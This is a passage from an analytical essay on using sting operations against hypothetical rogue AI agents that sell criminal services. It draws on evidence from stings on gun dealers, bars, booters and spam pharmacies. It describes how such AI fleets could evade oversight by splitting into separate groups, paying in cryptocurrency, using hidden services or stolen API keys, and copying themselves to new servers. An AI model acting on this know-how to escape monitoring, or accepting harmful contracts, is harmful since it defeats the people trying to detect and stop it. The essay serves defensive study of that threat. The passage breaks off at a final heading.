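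As in the earlier example of ten cautious instances, copies that decide alike are more likely to all refuse. If all 100 sellers always agree, the chance that they all refuse is 95% instead of 0.6%, but in the other 5% of cases all 100 accept. The table shows intermediate cases, in which the sellers are split into equal groups that decide independently, and members of the same group always agree.

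| Number of groups | Chance that all 100 refuse | Average number willing, when any are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 20 | 36% | 8 |
| 10 | 60% | 12 |
| 5 | 77% | 22 |
| 1 | 95% | 100 |

An average of five sellers accept in every row, but when sellers' decisions are more correlated, deterrence fails less often and more sellers accept when it does. A single client needs only one willing seller, so a defender worried about one attack should prefer a market of identical copies. But if ten clients are looking at once and each seller can handle one job, five independent sellers could serve only half of them, while a hundred willing copies could serve them all.

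Copies with identical weights can still make different decisions, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the 95% chance of refusal comes from this randomness, 100 copies behave like 100 independent sellers. If it reflects our uncertainty about the model, they all give the same answer. A developer could find out which is true by making the same offer to one model 100 times. A model that decides partly at random would accept about five times, while one with a fixed response would accept every time or never.

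Deterring only some sellers can still help, because clients then have to expose themselves to more strangers. If only 5% of sellers accept, a client has to approach 20 on average to hire one. Suppose 2% of apparent sellers are undercover officers who will arrest the client. If every real seller accepted, the client would have a 98% chance of hiring one before getting caught. If 95% of real sellers refused, that chance would fall to about 71%.

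A seller that ignores the risk of stings will tend to be caught by one. If a share q of its apparent clients are stings and the first sting puts it out of business, it serves an average of (1 − q)/q genuine clients before then. This average is one client when half are stings and one-ninth of a client when 90% are. A high share of stings would therefore protect against reckless sellers too, as long as new ones didn't keep replacing them.

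## What have stings done to sellers in human markets?

Police have run stings on human sellers for decades, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards in a handful of markets. The sellers included licensed gun dealers, who could lose their livelihood, and website operators, who could replace a lost web address within a day. If the expected-penalty model is right, stings should have worked better on the dealers.

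### Gun shops

About 1% of licensed American gun dealers sell most of the guns that turn up in crimes, according to Webster (2003). In November 1998, Chicago police ran stings that caught many of the top dozen such dealers making blatantly illegal sales. Federal agents then investigated these dealers, and several faced prosecution.

Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, studied Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, where the authorities had used stings and lawsuits against suspect dealers. They counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their retail sale. They looked for a break in the trend after the stings and compared the three cities with others that had no stings. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). The flow fell gradually in Detroit and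 did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities had no change when the flow fell in Chicago and Detroit.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces, offers an explanation for the difference in *Negative Features of Sting Operations*. Chicago publicised its stings heavily beforehand and backed them with lawsuits and licence suspensions, and the reduction lasted for all 12 months of the study. Gary had less publicity and no targeted enforcement. In the model, publicity raises a dealer's estimate of the sting share and enforcement raises the sanction. Because Chicago had more of both, the comparison can't show which mattered more, or how much the stings would have achieved without the lawsuits.

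A gun dealer is close to the ideal target for a sting, because one illegal sale brings in very little compared with the value of the business. Suppose the profit on a sale is $100 and losing the licence would cost $200,000. (All figures for gun dealers and AI sellers in this section are invented.) The customer pays at the till, so the dealer keeps the money even if the customer is an officer. The break-even sting share is therefore the profit divided by the sanction, or 0.05%, which means one undercover officer among every 2,000 suspicious customers would be enough to cancel the dealer's expected profit.

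### Alcohol and tobacco

The best evidence on how long deterrence lasts comes from bars and shops. Wagenaar, Toomey and Erickson (2005), in *Preventing youth access to alcohol*, followed 942 places that sold alcohol in 20 Midwestern cities. Every two weeks for four years, they sent buyers who were at least 21 but looked younger to try to buy alcohol without showing identification. According to UF Health's *Police alcohol checks put sales to teens on ice*, the buyers made 7,242 attempts and succeeded in about one in five.

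These purchases only measured how willing the sellers were. Separately, state and local authorities carried out 959 enforcement checks, in which an underage buyer tried to buy alcohol and a seller who agreed received a citation. The researchers could therefore see how each seller behaved before and after a check.

A check immediately reduced the likelihood of an illegal sale by 17%. In shops, the reduction shrank to 11% after two weeks and 3% after two months, and disappeared by three months. In bars and restaurants, it was 14% after two weeks, 11% after two months and 8.2% after three months.

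We estimate from these figures that checking a shop every three months would reduce illegal sales by about 6% on average, and checking once a year by less than 2%. For bars, quarterly checks would give a reduction of about 12%. These estimates assume that the effect fades in a straight line between the measurements and that each new check restores it to 17%. The trial had roughly one check per seller in four years. Wagenaar told UF Health that owners need an ongoing sense that they have a decent chance of getting caught.

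The checks mostly affected the places that received them and had little effect elsewhere in the city. This is discouraging for a defender who hopes to deter AI sellers it never checks. The effect may spread further among AI sellers, though, because instances in a fleet have a reason to warn each other and competing bars have no particular reason to.

Tobacco checks have had larger effects, but the studies are harder to interpret. In *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, a municipality gave shops information, sent in young-looking buyers and told the shops how they had done. The shops' refusal rate rose from 70.4% to 95.8%, while a comparison group's rose from 80% to 85.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from reminding honest shopkeepers about the rules. In California, minors' access to tobacco fell by 42% after a publicised sting operation,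 then began returning to its earlier level after a year, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Sting Operations According to Crime Targeted*.

Warning sellers about a sting doesn't always help. In *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age*, researchers in Lithuania told store chains in advance that test buyers were coming, but this made no significant difference to the results. Perhaps the warning never reached the cashiers, or perhaps nobody feared the consequences. If a fleet of AI sellers divides its work between instances, a warning could also fail to reach the instances that make the sales.

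### Stolen goods

In a fencing sting, police open a false shop that buys stolen property, so the thieves are the sellers. Among the older stings, this is the most similar to a defender posing as a client. Fencing stings were once very popular in the United States, where the Justice Department's Criminal Conspiracies Division counted more than 60 in 39 jurisdictions from 1974 onwards.

Langworthy (1989), in *Do Stings Control Crime?*, analysed crime over time around a 1985–86 sting in Birmingham, Alabama. He found that the sting served the police department's interests as an organisation but didn't reduce crime, and may have made things worse. He recommended that police seriously consider giving up the tactic.

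A false shop could increase theft by giving thieves another place to sell. Raub (1983) studied this for the Illinois Department of Law Enforcement, using two of its own projects. He compared crime levels before and during the operations and between areas, and found no sign that the operations had encouraged crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that the effect probably depends on the crime and the place.

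One weakness of fencing stings is that the theft comes before the sale. By the time a thief brings a car or a television to the false shop, a real person has already lost it, and the police then pay the thief for it. A sting on a gun dealer or an AI seller can avoid this if the buyer asks for something that hasn't been done yet. But a defender who bought a database that a rogue AI agent had already stolen would be paying for a real break-in, much as the police in Birmingham paid for real thefts.

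Langworthy's result also shows that severe punishment isn't enough by itself to deter theft. Fencing stings usually ended in mass arrests, with conviction rates of around 90%. But the police had to keep the sting secret while it was running, so thieves had no reason to be more afraid than usual.

### How long the effects last

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing judges that, across many kinds of crime, the major effect of stings is "immediate and temporary". Where researchers collected the data, crime usually fell for three months to a year at best. Most studies that found longer benefits also involved other police measures, so it isn't clear how much the stings contributed.

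The Center also warns that police may publish mainly their successes. Many reports only count arrests, which are little evidence of deterrence, since every seller caught is one who wasn't deterred. In one Californian county, police frequently arrested prostitutes in stings, but the prostitutes soon returned to the streets. In another operation, drug trafficking fell significantly in the target area, but there was some evidence that it had moved elsewhere.

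### Online markets

Online sellers are a better comparison for AI sellers, because they can move to a new server or address without leaving home. In 2017, police shut AlphaBay, an online market for illegal goods, and many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring it. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the operation. Hansa's server had moved from the Netherlands to Lithuania, but police found it again through a payment from a Bitcoin address recorded in the old server's logs.

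The police in this case posed as a marketplace rather than a client. Closing one market normally sends its users to another, and the police took advantage of this by controlling the other market. The operation relied on secrecy, so it mainly produced information. Vu and colleagues summarise an earlier study of cybercrime forums, which found that police action deterred users only slightly. Some users said they had stopped, while others said they had changed their methods or moved to another site.

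The data are much better for "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Prices start at a few dollars a month. *Booting the booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records to examine several police and industry measures, and concluded that the market was unusually vulnerable to them. Widespread arrests and takedowns worked, as did closing a forum section where booters found customers.

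But the effects were brief. In December 2018, American authorities and their partners seized 15 booter domains, and attacks fell for only a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes one seized booter whose owner had registered a spare domain in June and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the spare domain was among the world's million most visited sites.

Four years later, police tried again on a larger scale. They made test purchases to confirm that the sites sold attacks, then seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters on 14 December 2022. This took about half of all working booters offline. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December.

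Vu and colleagues, some of whom had worked with the police on the operation, tracked the results using two networks of decoy servers, a security company's records and the booters' own published attack counts. After the first wave:

- 23 of the 48 booters never came back, and the other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours.
- Visits to the new domains were 80–90% below the old level.
- Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but recovered within about six weeks.

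The second wave had no clear effect on the number of attacks, and all 11 booters returned, after a median of 42 hours. Operators had also become better prepared. They took a median of eight hours to get a newly registered domain working after the first wave, and two hours after the second.

Even the 20–40% estimate may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sources had recorded a significant drop the previous December, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the effect of the police action.

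Repeated takedowns may still be useful despite the weaker result in May, because the first wave had already driven out many of the less committed operators. One wrote the next day that the income was risky and unsustainable, and another later tried to sell their site's source code. Most of those who faced the second wave had already been caught once and decided to continue, so they were probably harder to deter than the average booter operator in 2022. A defender could expect the same pattern with AI sellers, because the first stings would remove or frighten the easiest targets.

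Police also tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and appeared to stop the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. During the later operation, the agency ran false booter sites that showed a warning to anyone who registered. The sites attracted 7,001 visits in two months, but interest fell sharply after about a week.

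### Why new sellers appear

The booters that returned had lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Much of the recovery came from small new booters. Customers still wanted attacks and could buy them from other sellers.

This problem generally arises when sellers are removed, because the rest can charge more and the higher price attracts newcomers. A simple model shows how much of the original reduction remains. Set the initial price and quantity of sales to 1, and suppose police remove a fraction r of the sellers. Let ε measure how easily sellers enter or expand, so that a 1% rise in price increases the amount on offer by about ε%. Let η measure how strongly clients react to price, so that the same rise reduces demand by about η%.

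- At price P, the remaining sellers and newcomers offer (1 − r) × P^ε.
- Clients want to buy P^(−η).
- The two are equal when P^(ε + η) = 1/(1 − r).
- Putting this price into the demand formula gives the new level of sales:

sales = (1 − r)^(η/(ε + η))

Suppose police remove half of the sellers, and a 10% price rise reduces demand by about 5% (η = 0.5). The table shows the result for three invented values of ε.

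| Ease of entry (ε) | Fall in sales after half the sellers are removed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 10 | 3% |

When entry is very easy, removing sellers achieves almost nothing. Gun dealing is hard to enter because a newcomer needs a licence and suitable premises. The illegal trade can also be highly concentrated. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) report in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* that a single Milwaukee store once sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from the city's criminals soon after retail sale. Booters are much easier to replace, but each one still needs a person to run it. Collier and colleagues describe this work as tedious and low-status, and suggest targeting the people who manage the servers.

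AI sellers could be even easier to replace, since a fleet with money and a spare server can start another copy without recruiting anybody. Sales of AI crime tools already work partly this way, although people run them. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web*, describes automated chat accounts that act as "unmanned storefronts". If police close the website, the chat account keeps selling, and if they close that too, customers can still learn where to go from a forum post. Halcyon sells protection against such criminals, so it has an interest in making them sound formidable, but Vu and colleagues saw booters use chat channels similarly, to announce their new domains.

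Even when sellers can be copied, a shortage of computing power can limit entry. If rogue AI agents can't get more of it, ε falls and removing a seller does more good. When there are very few clients, though, computing power has to be tightly limited for this to help. If only three people a year want help with mass killing, one surviving seller with three available instances could serve them all.

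Replacement is less of a problem for deterrence than for removal. A new seller takes over the clients of one that was shut down, but it faces the same risk of stings, so it must charge more to make the work worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $5,000 job had a minimum price of $6,375 when a fifth of clients were stings and the seller had $500 to lose. If entry is so easy that competition keeps the price at this minimum, and η is again 0.5, sales fall by about 11%. With $900,000 to lose, the minimum is $231,250 and sales fall by about 85%, assuming clients respond to price the same way over such a wide range. Deterrence works only if newcomers know about the risk, and many would presumably have to learn it by getting caught.

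### Does the effect follow the size of the loss?

If the model is right, stings should have the largest and longest-lasting effects on sellers with the most to lose. The table lists the main cases roughly in order of how much a caught seller stood to lose. The exception is the thieves, who are listed last because their losses are hard to compare with the loss of a business.

| Sellers | What a caught seller could lose | First effect | Duration |
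|---|---|---|---|
| Gun dealers in Chicago | Licence, business, possible prosecution | 46% fewer new guns reaching criminals | At least 12 months |
| Bars and restaurants | A citation, with the licence possibly at risk | 17% fewer illegal sales | About half left after three months |
| Shops selling alcohol | The same | 17% fewer illegal sales | Gone within three months |
| Booters, first wave | Domain and most visitors, with a few arrests | At most 20–40% fewer attacks | About six weeks |
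| Booters, second wave | Domain | No clear change | None |
| Thieves in Birmingham | Freedom | No fall, possibly a rise | None |

Among the businesses, how long the effect lasted follows the expected order. One trial covered both bars and shops and found an initial effect of the same size in each, but bars stayed cautious for longer. A bar that loses its alcohol licence may have to close, while a grocery shop can go on selling food. That could explain the difference, but so could staff turnover or how often managers talk to staff.

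The size of the first effect doesn't follow the order. Booter attacks fell by a larger percentage than illegal alcohol sales, even though a domain costs much less than a licence. One reason is that police hit half of the booters on the same day, while the alcohol figure is the effect of one check on one seller. The percentages also measure different outcomes: guns, beer sales and internet attacks.

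The thieves don't fit the pattern, since prison is at least as serious as losing a shop. Gary's gun dealers don't fit it either, because they too had valuable licences. Both cases make sense if the sellers didn't expect to get caught, but this explanation is easy to supply afterwards, and it means that what sellers stand to lose can't predict the result by itself.

There are also too few cases to conclude much from the order. If we treat gun dealers, alcohol sellers and booters as three cases, they would fall into the predicted order of duration one time in six by chance. Their markets also differ in publicity, ease of entry and how often police came back, and any of these differences could produce the same order. The evidence fits the idea that sellers with little to lose recover quickly, but it doesn't show how many months a given sanction would deter sellers.

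The booters are the most useful precedent for AI sellers, but they lost more than the price of a domain. Losing 80–90% of their visitors presumably hurt them badly, which supports the earlier argument that an established name is valuable even when a new one is almost free. A fleet that found its clients through private referrals might lose much less. The booters' operators were also people, who could go to prison or lose interest, and 23 of the first 48 booters never returned. A fleet might treat losing one server as a routine expense.

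Licensed dealers and bars also differ from AI sellers because they can refuse an illegal sale and still earn a good living. A rogue AI agent with plenty of ordinary programming work would be in a similar position, and might refuse a dangerous contract to protect the rest of its business. One with no other income would have less reason to refuse.

Finally, these researchers all studied events they could count. A 20% fall is visible when there are thousands of attacks a week, and police records show how many new guns turn up in crimes. But if three clients a year sought help with mass killing, and stings cut the number who found it from two to one, nobody could distinguish that drop from chance.

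## What can a sting reveal about hosting, payments and compute?

A defender can list exactly what a sting purchase revealed, even if nobody can ever measure whether stings deter AI sellers from helping with mass killing. To get paid, a seller has to tell its client where to send the money. It also needs an account or a website to talk to the client, and a computer to do the work. Each of these usually depends on a company that could cut the seller off if a defender told the company which customer to look at. How much this would hurt the seller depends on how quickly it could find a replacement.

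The best evidence comes from researchers who spent more than two years buying pills and pirated software from spammers. As before, the figures for AI sellers are invented.

### Buying from spammers

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which companies the spam business depended on. They collected almost a billion web links from three months of spam in 2010 and picked out those advertising medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. Most of the sites belonged to "affiliate programmes", businesses that supplied the goods and took the payments on behalf of many independent spammers. The researchers then placed orders, each with a new prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them the payment records, which identified the seller's bank.

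One order shows how many businesses a single sale can involve. Hijacked computers sent an email advertising a pharmacy, whose web address came from a Russian registrar (a company that sells web addresses). A machine in China directed visitors to the site, which ran on a server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

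Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 received authorisation and 56 led to a completed payment. Even the 20 that were authorised but not completed revealed the seller's bank. The exercise was cheap, since no affiliate programme received more than $277.

The 76 payments went to only 13 banks. When the researchers weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. Other suppliers were fairly concentrated too. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the web addresses, and a Romanian company hosted more than 10% of the web servers.

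However, sellers could replace some suppliers much more easily than others. A new web address cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a basic server from a company that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A new account for card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would accept such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore concluded that the banks were the weak point. They suggested that American banks blacklist the few banks that served spammers and refuse card payments to them. They thought test purchases could keep the blacklist up to date faster than sellers could open new accounts.

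### When the banks acted

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. A company could buy a counterfeit of its own product, find out which bank took the payment, and complain to the card network, which then told the bank to deal with the seller or risk a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, had already been placing orders with many of the affected sellers, so they could see what happened next. Their data covered about 170 complaints and 676 attempted orders from 40 affiliate programmes. Of those orders, 429 succeeded and went through 30 banks.

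An account that received a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

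Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but they hardly changed how often sales stopped altogether. The exception was pirated software, where sales stopped after 38% of accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. The 38% is only six accounts out of 16, but what sellers wrote at the time supports the finding. In November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon announced that all such programmes had closed.

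This was an exaggeration, since two programmes kept their accounts by dropping the products of the company that had complained. But the campaign did far more damage than the scattered complaints against pharmacies. McCoy and colleagues think it worked because the software company went after every programme and then every new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately.

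The pharmacies had a larger and more profitable market, and most of them survived. They still suffered, and one of their advertisers complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, so a programme that lost its account could lose more than $1 million. The bank already held the money that the seller would lose as a sanction, and a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could trigger that loss.

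The sellers adapted. After Visa announced stricter rules, the share of the pharmacies' payments that carried the correct label for medicines fell from about 90% to around 30%. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some pharmacies also began asking customers for more proof of identity, which made test purchases harder but drove away real buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through.

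Other researchers have had some success against sellers of services, which are closer to what a rogue AI agent would offer. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied action against the payment accounts of booters, the attack-for-hire websites discussed in the previous section. He found that this action could limit the booters' operations and make it riskier for them to accept payments. Google (2015) reported a smaller success against people who register its accounts in bulk to sell them. It studied what these sellers depended on and used the findings to raise the black-market price of the accounts by 30–40%. A rogue AI agent that needed such accounts would probably pay the higher price.

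### Does cryptocurrency remove the bottleneck?

Some of the sellers who lost their card payments in 2011 and 2012 tried Bitcoin, apparently without success. McCoy and colleagues suggest that whether such an alternative works depends on how familiar customers are with it and how much they want the product. Someone who wanted a cheap copy of an office program could easily go elsewhere, but a client seeking help with mass killing would be much more determined and probably wouldn't expect to pay by card.

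So an AI seller could probably avoid the bottleneck that ruined the software sellers. No bank can close a cryptocurrency wallet or hold back its revenue against bad behaviour, and the seller can create another wallet for free. But most cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, and a sting gives investigators one recorded payment that they know went to the seller.

Payments can reveal that one person runs many seemingly separate sites, as they did in Operation Alice, which police announced in 2026. ITPro's *Dark web platforms taken down in international operation* describes more than 373,000 fraudulent websites that advertised child sexual abuse material and cybercrime services, took customers' money and delivered nothing. Many of the sites looked too small to be worth investigating. Analysts compared their cryptocurrency payments and found that one person ran them all, whom police identified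 as a 35-year-old man in China. Police seized 105 servers and identified 440 customers. However, the operation had begun in mid-2021 and the man was still wanted when police announced the results, and a fleet of AI agents could change a great deal about itself in that time.

Investigators can also target criminals when they exchange cryptocurrency for cash. Anurag Murarka, an Indian national who used the name "ElonmuskWHM", ran a service that accepted cryptocurrency and mailed cash to customers. He and his partners laundered more than $20 million, according to *International Crypto Vendor Sentenced for Money Laundering Conspiracy* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Kentucky. After arresting him in 2023, the FBI secretly took over his online identity and ran the business for nearly a year. It prevented criminals from taking over financial accounts holding more than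 $1.4 million, seized millions of dollars and took action against several customers.

The customers came to the FBI, much as AlphaBay's users had come to the Dutch police at Hansa. A defender who controlled a service that many AI sellers relied on could similarly learn about all of them without approaching each one as a client. But the defender would have to keep the service running. 404 Media's *‘Elon Musk’ Was a Prolific Money Launderer for Hackers and Drug Traffickers* reports that the FBI may have handed tens of thousands of dollars to criminals while trying to identify them.

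Murarka charged a 20% fee, according to Gizmodo, which roughly indicates how much some criminals will pay to avoid the checks at banks and ordinary exchanges. An AI seller might not have to pay such a fee, because it doesn't need cash. If a hosting company accepts cryptocurrency, the seller can spend its earnings directly on servers.

Cryptocurrency therefore moves the bottleneck from banks to the companies that rent out computers without asking who the customer is. We don't know how many of these companies exist, or how many could supply the expensive hardware that a capable model needs. Researchers could find out the same way Levchenko and colleagues found the banks, by placing orders and seeing who fulfils them. If three companies served most of the market, identifying them would be as useful to a defender as identifying the three banks was.

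### Conversations with scammers

A defender may be able to learn where the money goes without completing a purchase. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) studied a system in which a language model posed as a victim in emails to known scammers. A person checked every message before sending it. Over five months, the system contacted 2,638 scammers. Of these, 1,285 replied and 466 (17.7% of those contacted) gave details of an account for receiving the money, or about three accounts a day.

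Half of the successful conversations produced an account within 3.3 days, and 90% within 19 days. In the part of the study where staff could edit the model's messages, the success rate was almost the same, but 90% of the successes came within about a week. Speed matters because scammers soon abandon their addresses. Roughly half of those who never replied had email accounts that were already inactive when the system wrote to them.

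The system's owners reported the accounts to banks and the authorities. The success rate doesn't measure how many accounts the banks closed, or whether losing them affected the scammers. Many were "mule" accounts, which belong to people who move money for criminals, and scammers may see these as disposable.

Other systems use the same approach on messaging apps. *Victim as a Service* (2025) presents a system that can identify the apps and payment accounts that different groups of scammers use. *Anansi* (2026) describes one that talks to scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, and people step in when its replies might seem suspicious.

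An AI seller might reveal its payment details even more readily, since any client it accepts has to know where to pay. Automation would also let a defender run more stings on the same budget. But the seller's side of the conversation would take little human time either, whereas the scammers in these studies were probably mostly people, who lost the time they spent writing to a machine.

### Where the computing runs

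A purchase reveals much less about the seller's computers. The machine that answers the client's messages may be far from the one that runs the model. The seller can also use a hidden service, a website designed to conceal its server's location. IRS-CI (2021), the criminal investigation arm of the American tax authority, told a court that neither public records nor ordinary investigative methods could find the server behind one. Investigators sometimes find the server anyway, as they did with Hansa, but in that case a payment led them to it.

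Following payments can lead investigators to a seller's compute only if the seller pays for it, and some criminals now run AI agents on models that someone else is paying for. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that uses stolen keys, the codes that give customers access to a company's AI models. The tool's seller runs no model of its own. Buyers supply stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the keys' owners are billed for the use.

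In that case, tracing payments for the computing leads to the victim. But the theft leaves other evidence. The victim may notice an unexpectedly large bill, and the model provider may have a record of the agent's requests. The provider can then cancel the key, although the thief may soon find another. One reseller on the criminal forums offered access to a popular model for about 5% of the official price.

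Symantec's decoy server took advantage of this kind of theft. The malicious agent searched the internet for unprotected AI models and used them to do its thinking. It had to send instructions to any model it used, so when it tried to use the decoy, it sent them to Symantec. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the instructions described about 74 tools and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests in total.

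Symantec learned a lot from this about how the agent worked but not who ran it, because using a stranger's model also helps hide the user's identity. A purchase reveals the account that receives the money but not the instructions or the model. A defender could therefore learn more by combining the two kinds of evidence, if it could show that both concerned the same seller.

Decoys can also reveal what an agent is doing to other people. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used one of the company's decoys to run an agent against a French shopping website and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity and Symantec both sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise dramatic cases.

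Agents sometimes expose themselves by accident. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes how a hacker's agent started a file server in its home directory, which gave researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks an unusually complete view of the operation. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* suggests that defenders could cause such mistakes deliberately. It tested decoys and traps against AI attackers on 11 practice machines, and reports that some techniques might give the defender access to the attacker's systems. But if the agent is running on stolen machines, those systems belong to another victim.

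Criminals who want more privacy can run an agent on a rented server using an open-weight model. Help Net Security reports that mentions of open-weight models rose sharply on criminal forums between February and August 2026. With this setup, no model provider sees what the agent is doing, so the hosting company may be the only business that can identify the customer or switch the agent off. But the agent has to pay rent, and a defender can try to trace the payments. An AI seller would face the same choice between leaving evidence with a model provider and leaving it with a host.

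The next table summarises who could act on each discovery.

| What the defender finds | Who could act | How easily the seller could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Account for card payments | Bank or card network | Days or weeks, with a possible loss of withheld revenue |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Exchange or cash-out service, if the seller uses one | Immediately and for free, apart from any money seized |
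| Web address | Registrar | Within minutes, for a few dollars |
| Rented server | Hosting or cloud company | Quickly for a simple website, probably more slowly for a large model |
| Stolen access to a model | Model provider or the victim | As soon as it can steal or buy another key |

### Counting sellers

A defender can repeat its stings to estimate how many sellers it hasn't found. Biologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

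Suppose one round of stings identifies 20 sellers and a second identifies 25, of which ten had already appeared in the first round. So 40% of the sellers in the second round were already known. If that round was a fair sample, the first one must have found about 40% of all sellers, and 20 is 40% of 50. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in each round and m is the number found in both:

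estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 25 / 10 = 50

The defender has identified 35 of an estimated 50 sellers, so about 15 remain unknown. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate quite wrong. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from the 35 already identified to about 63.

The bigger problem is recognising the same seller twice. Unlike a marked fish, a seller can change its name, wallet and server between rounds. If the defender fails to recognise five of the ten repeat sellers, the estimate doubles. Shared services can cause the opposite mistake. If five new sellers use the same payment service as sellers from the first round, the defender may wrongly count them as repeats.

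| | Found in both rounds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller recognised correctly | 10 | 50 |
| Five repeat sellers missed | 5 | 100 |
| Five new sellers mistaken for old ones | 15 | 33 |

Sellers that share a payment account may not share an owner. In the study by McCoy and colleagues, some programmes used the same account because the same people owned them, but others seemed to have only a payment processor in common. A shared host is even weaker evidence of common control, because thousands of unrelated customers may rent from the same company. A wallet that several instances can all spend from is much stronger evidence.

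Some sellers are also easier to find than others. Suppose 40 sellers advertise openly and another 60 take only private referrals. If each round finds a random half of the open sellers, it will identify 20, and about ten will appear in both rounds. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is correct for the open market but misses the 60 private sellers, perhaps including those a serious client would use.

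The estimate also fails if the defender shuts down all 20 sellers after the first round, because none of them can appear in the second and the formula divides by zero. If the defender leaves them running but they realise what happened, they may avoid strangers for a while. The second round will then find fewer of them, and the estimate will be too high.

Finally, the defender has to decide what counts as one seller. An investigator who counted websites in Operation Alice would have found 373,000 sellers instead of one. The spam in Click Trajectories advertised 69,002 web addresses, which belonged to 45 affiliate programmes. The estimate of 50 AI sellers might likewise be a count of trading names, and if ten fleets each use five names, there are only ten sellers to deter.

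### Does copying help the defender?

Those ten fleets would be fairly easy to find if each used one wallet for all five of its names. A defender who investigated 20 of the 50 names at random would find more than nine of the fleets on average. Copying helps the defender here, because tracing one copy's payments leads to all the others in its fleet. If every name had its own wallet and its own host, the same 20 investigations would reveal nothing about the other 30 names.

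A fleet can limit what one discovery costs it, the L in the earlier sanction formula, by splitting into separate groups. We can estimate how far it is worth going. Let V be the value of everything the fleet has at stake, k the number of equal groups, F the monthly cost of keeping one group separate, and s the average number of times a month that the defender traces and destroys a group. If the fleet rebuilds each group it loses:

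monthly cost = kF + sV/k

The first term rises as the fleet splits into more groups, while the second falls because each group is worth less. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at k = √(sV/F). The monthly cost is then 2√(sVF).

Suppose V is $500,000, F is $1,000, and the defender traces a group once every five months, so s is 0.2. An undivided fleet would lose an average of $101,000 a month, and splitting into ten groups would cut this to $20,000. Of that, $10,000 goes to keeping the groups apart, which the fleet has to pay even in months when the defender finds nothing.

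If the defender doubles its rate of success, the fleet splits further and its cost rises by only about 41%, to $28,000. Doubling F raises the cost by the same amount. Stricter identity checks at banks and hosting companies could therefore raise the fleet's cost as much as doubling the rate of successful stings, and they might be easier to arrange.

Some human sellers have relied on one payment account at a time, while others have kept several. In *Priceless*, a pharmacy programme called Mailien used one at a time and couldn't take the researchers' orders while it was switching to another. A competitor, 33Drugs, paid to keep accounts at several banks so it could send payments elsewhere if one closed. Most sellers in *Click Trajectories* used few of the registrars and networks in the study, and half of the programmes used no more than 8% of them. They may have found using more too much trouble,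 which would be less of an obstacle to an AI agent that could do the paperwork easily.

Separating the groups completely would still be difficult. In early 2011, six large pharmacy programmes moved from one bank in Azerbaijan to another at about the same time, which suggested that they shared a payment provider. Copies of an AI model also share weights, which they can't easily replace. If one copy makes a mistake like publishing its own files, as the agent described earlier did, others may well repeat it, even if they use different hosts and have never communicated.

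But copying can make a discovery outdated before anyone uses it. The card networks often took up to a month to get a seller's account closed, which was fast enough because sellers needed days or weeks to replace it. If a fleet can copy itself to a new server in an hour and open a new wallet for free, a report that reaches the hosting company a month later will probably describe a server the fleet no longer uses.

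## Should a defender use stings to deter or to learn?

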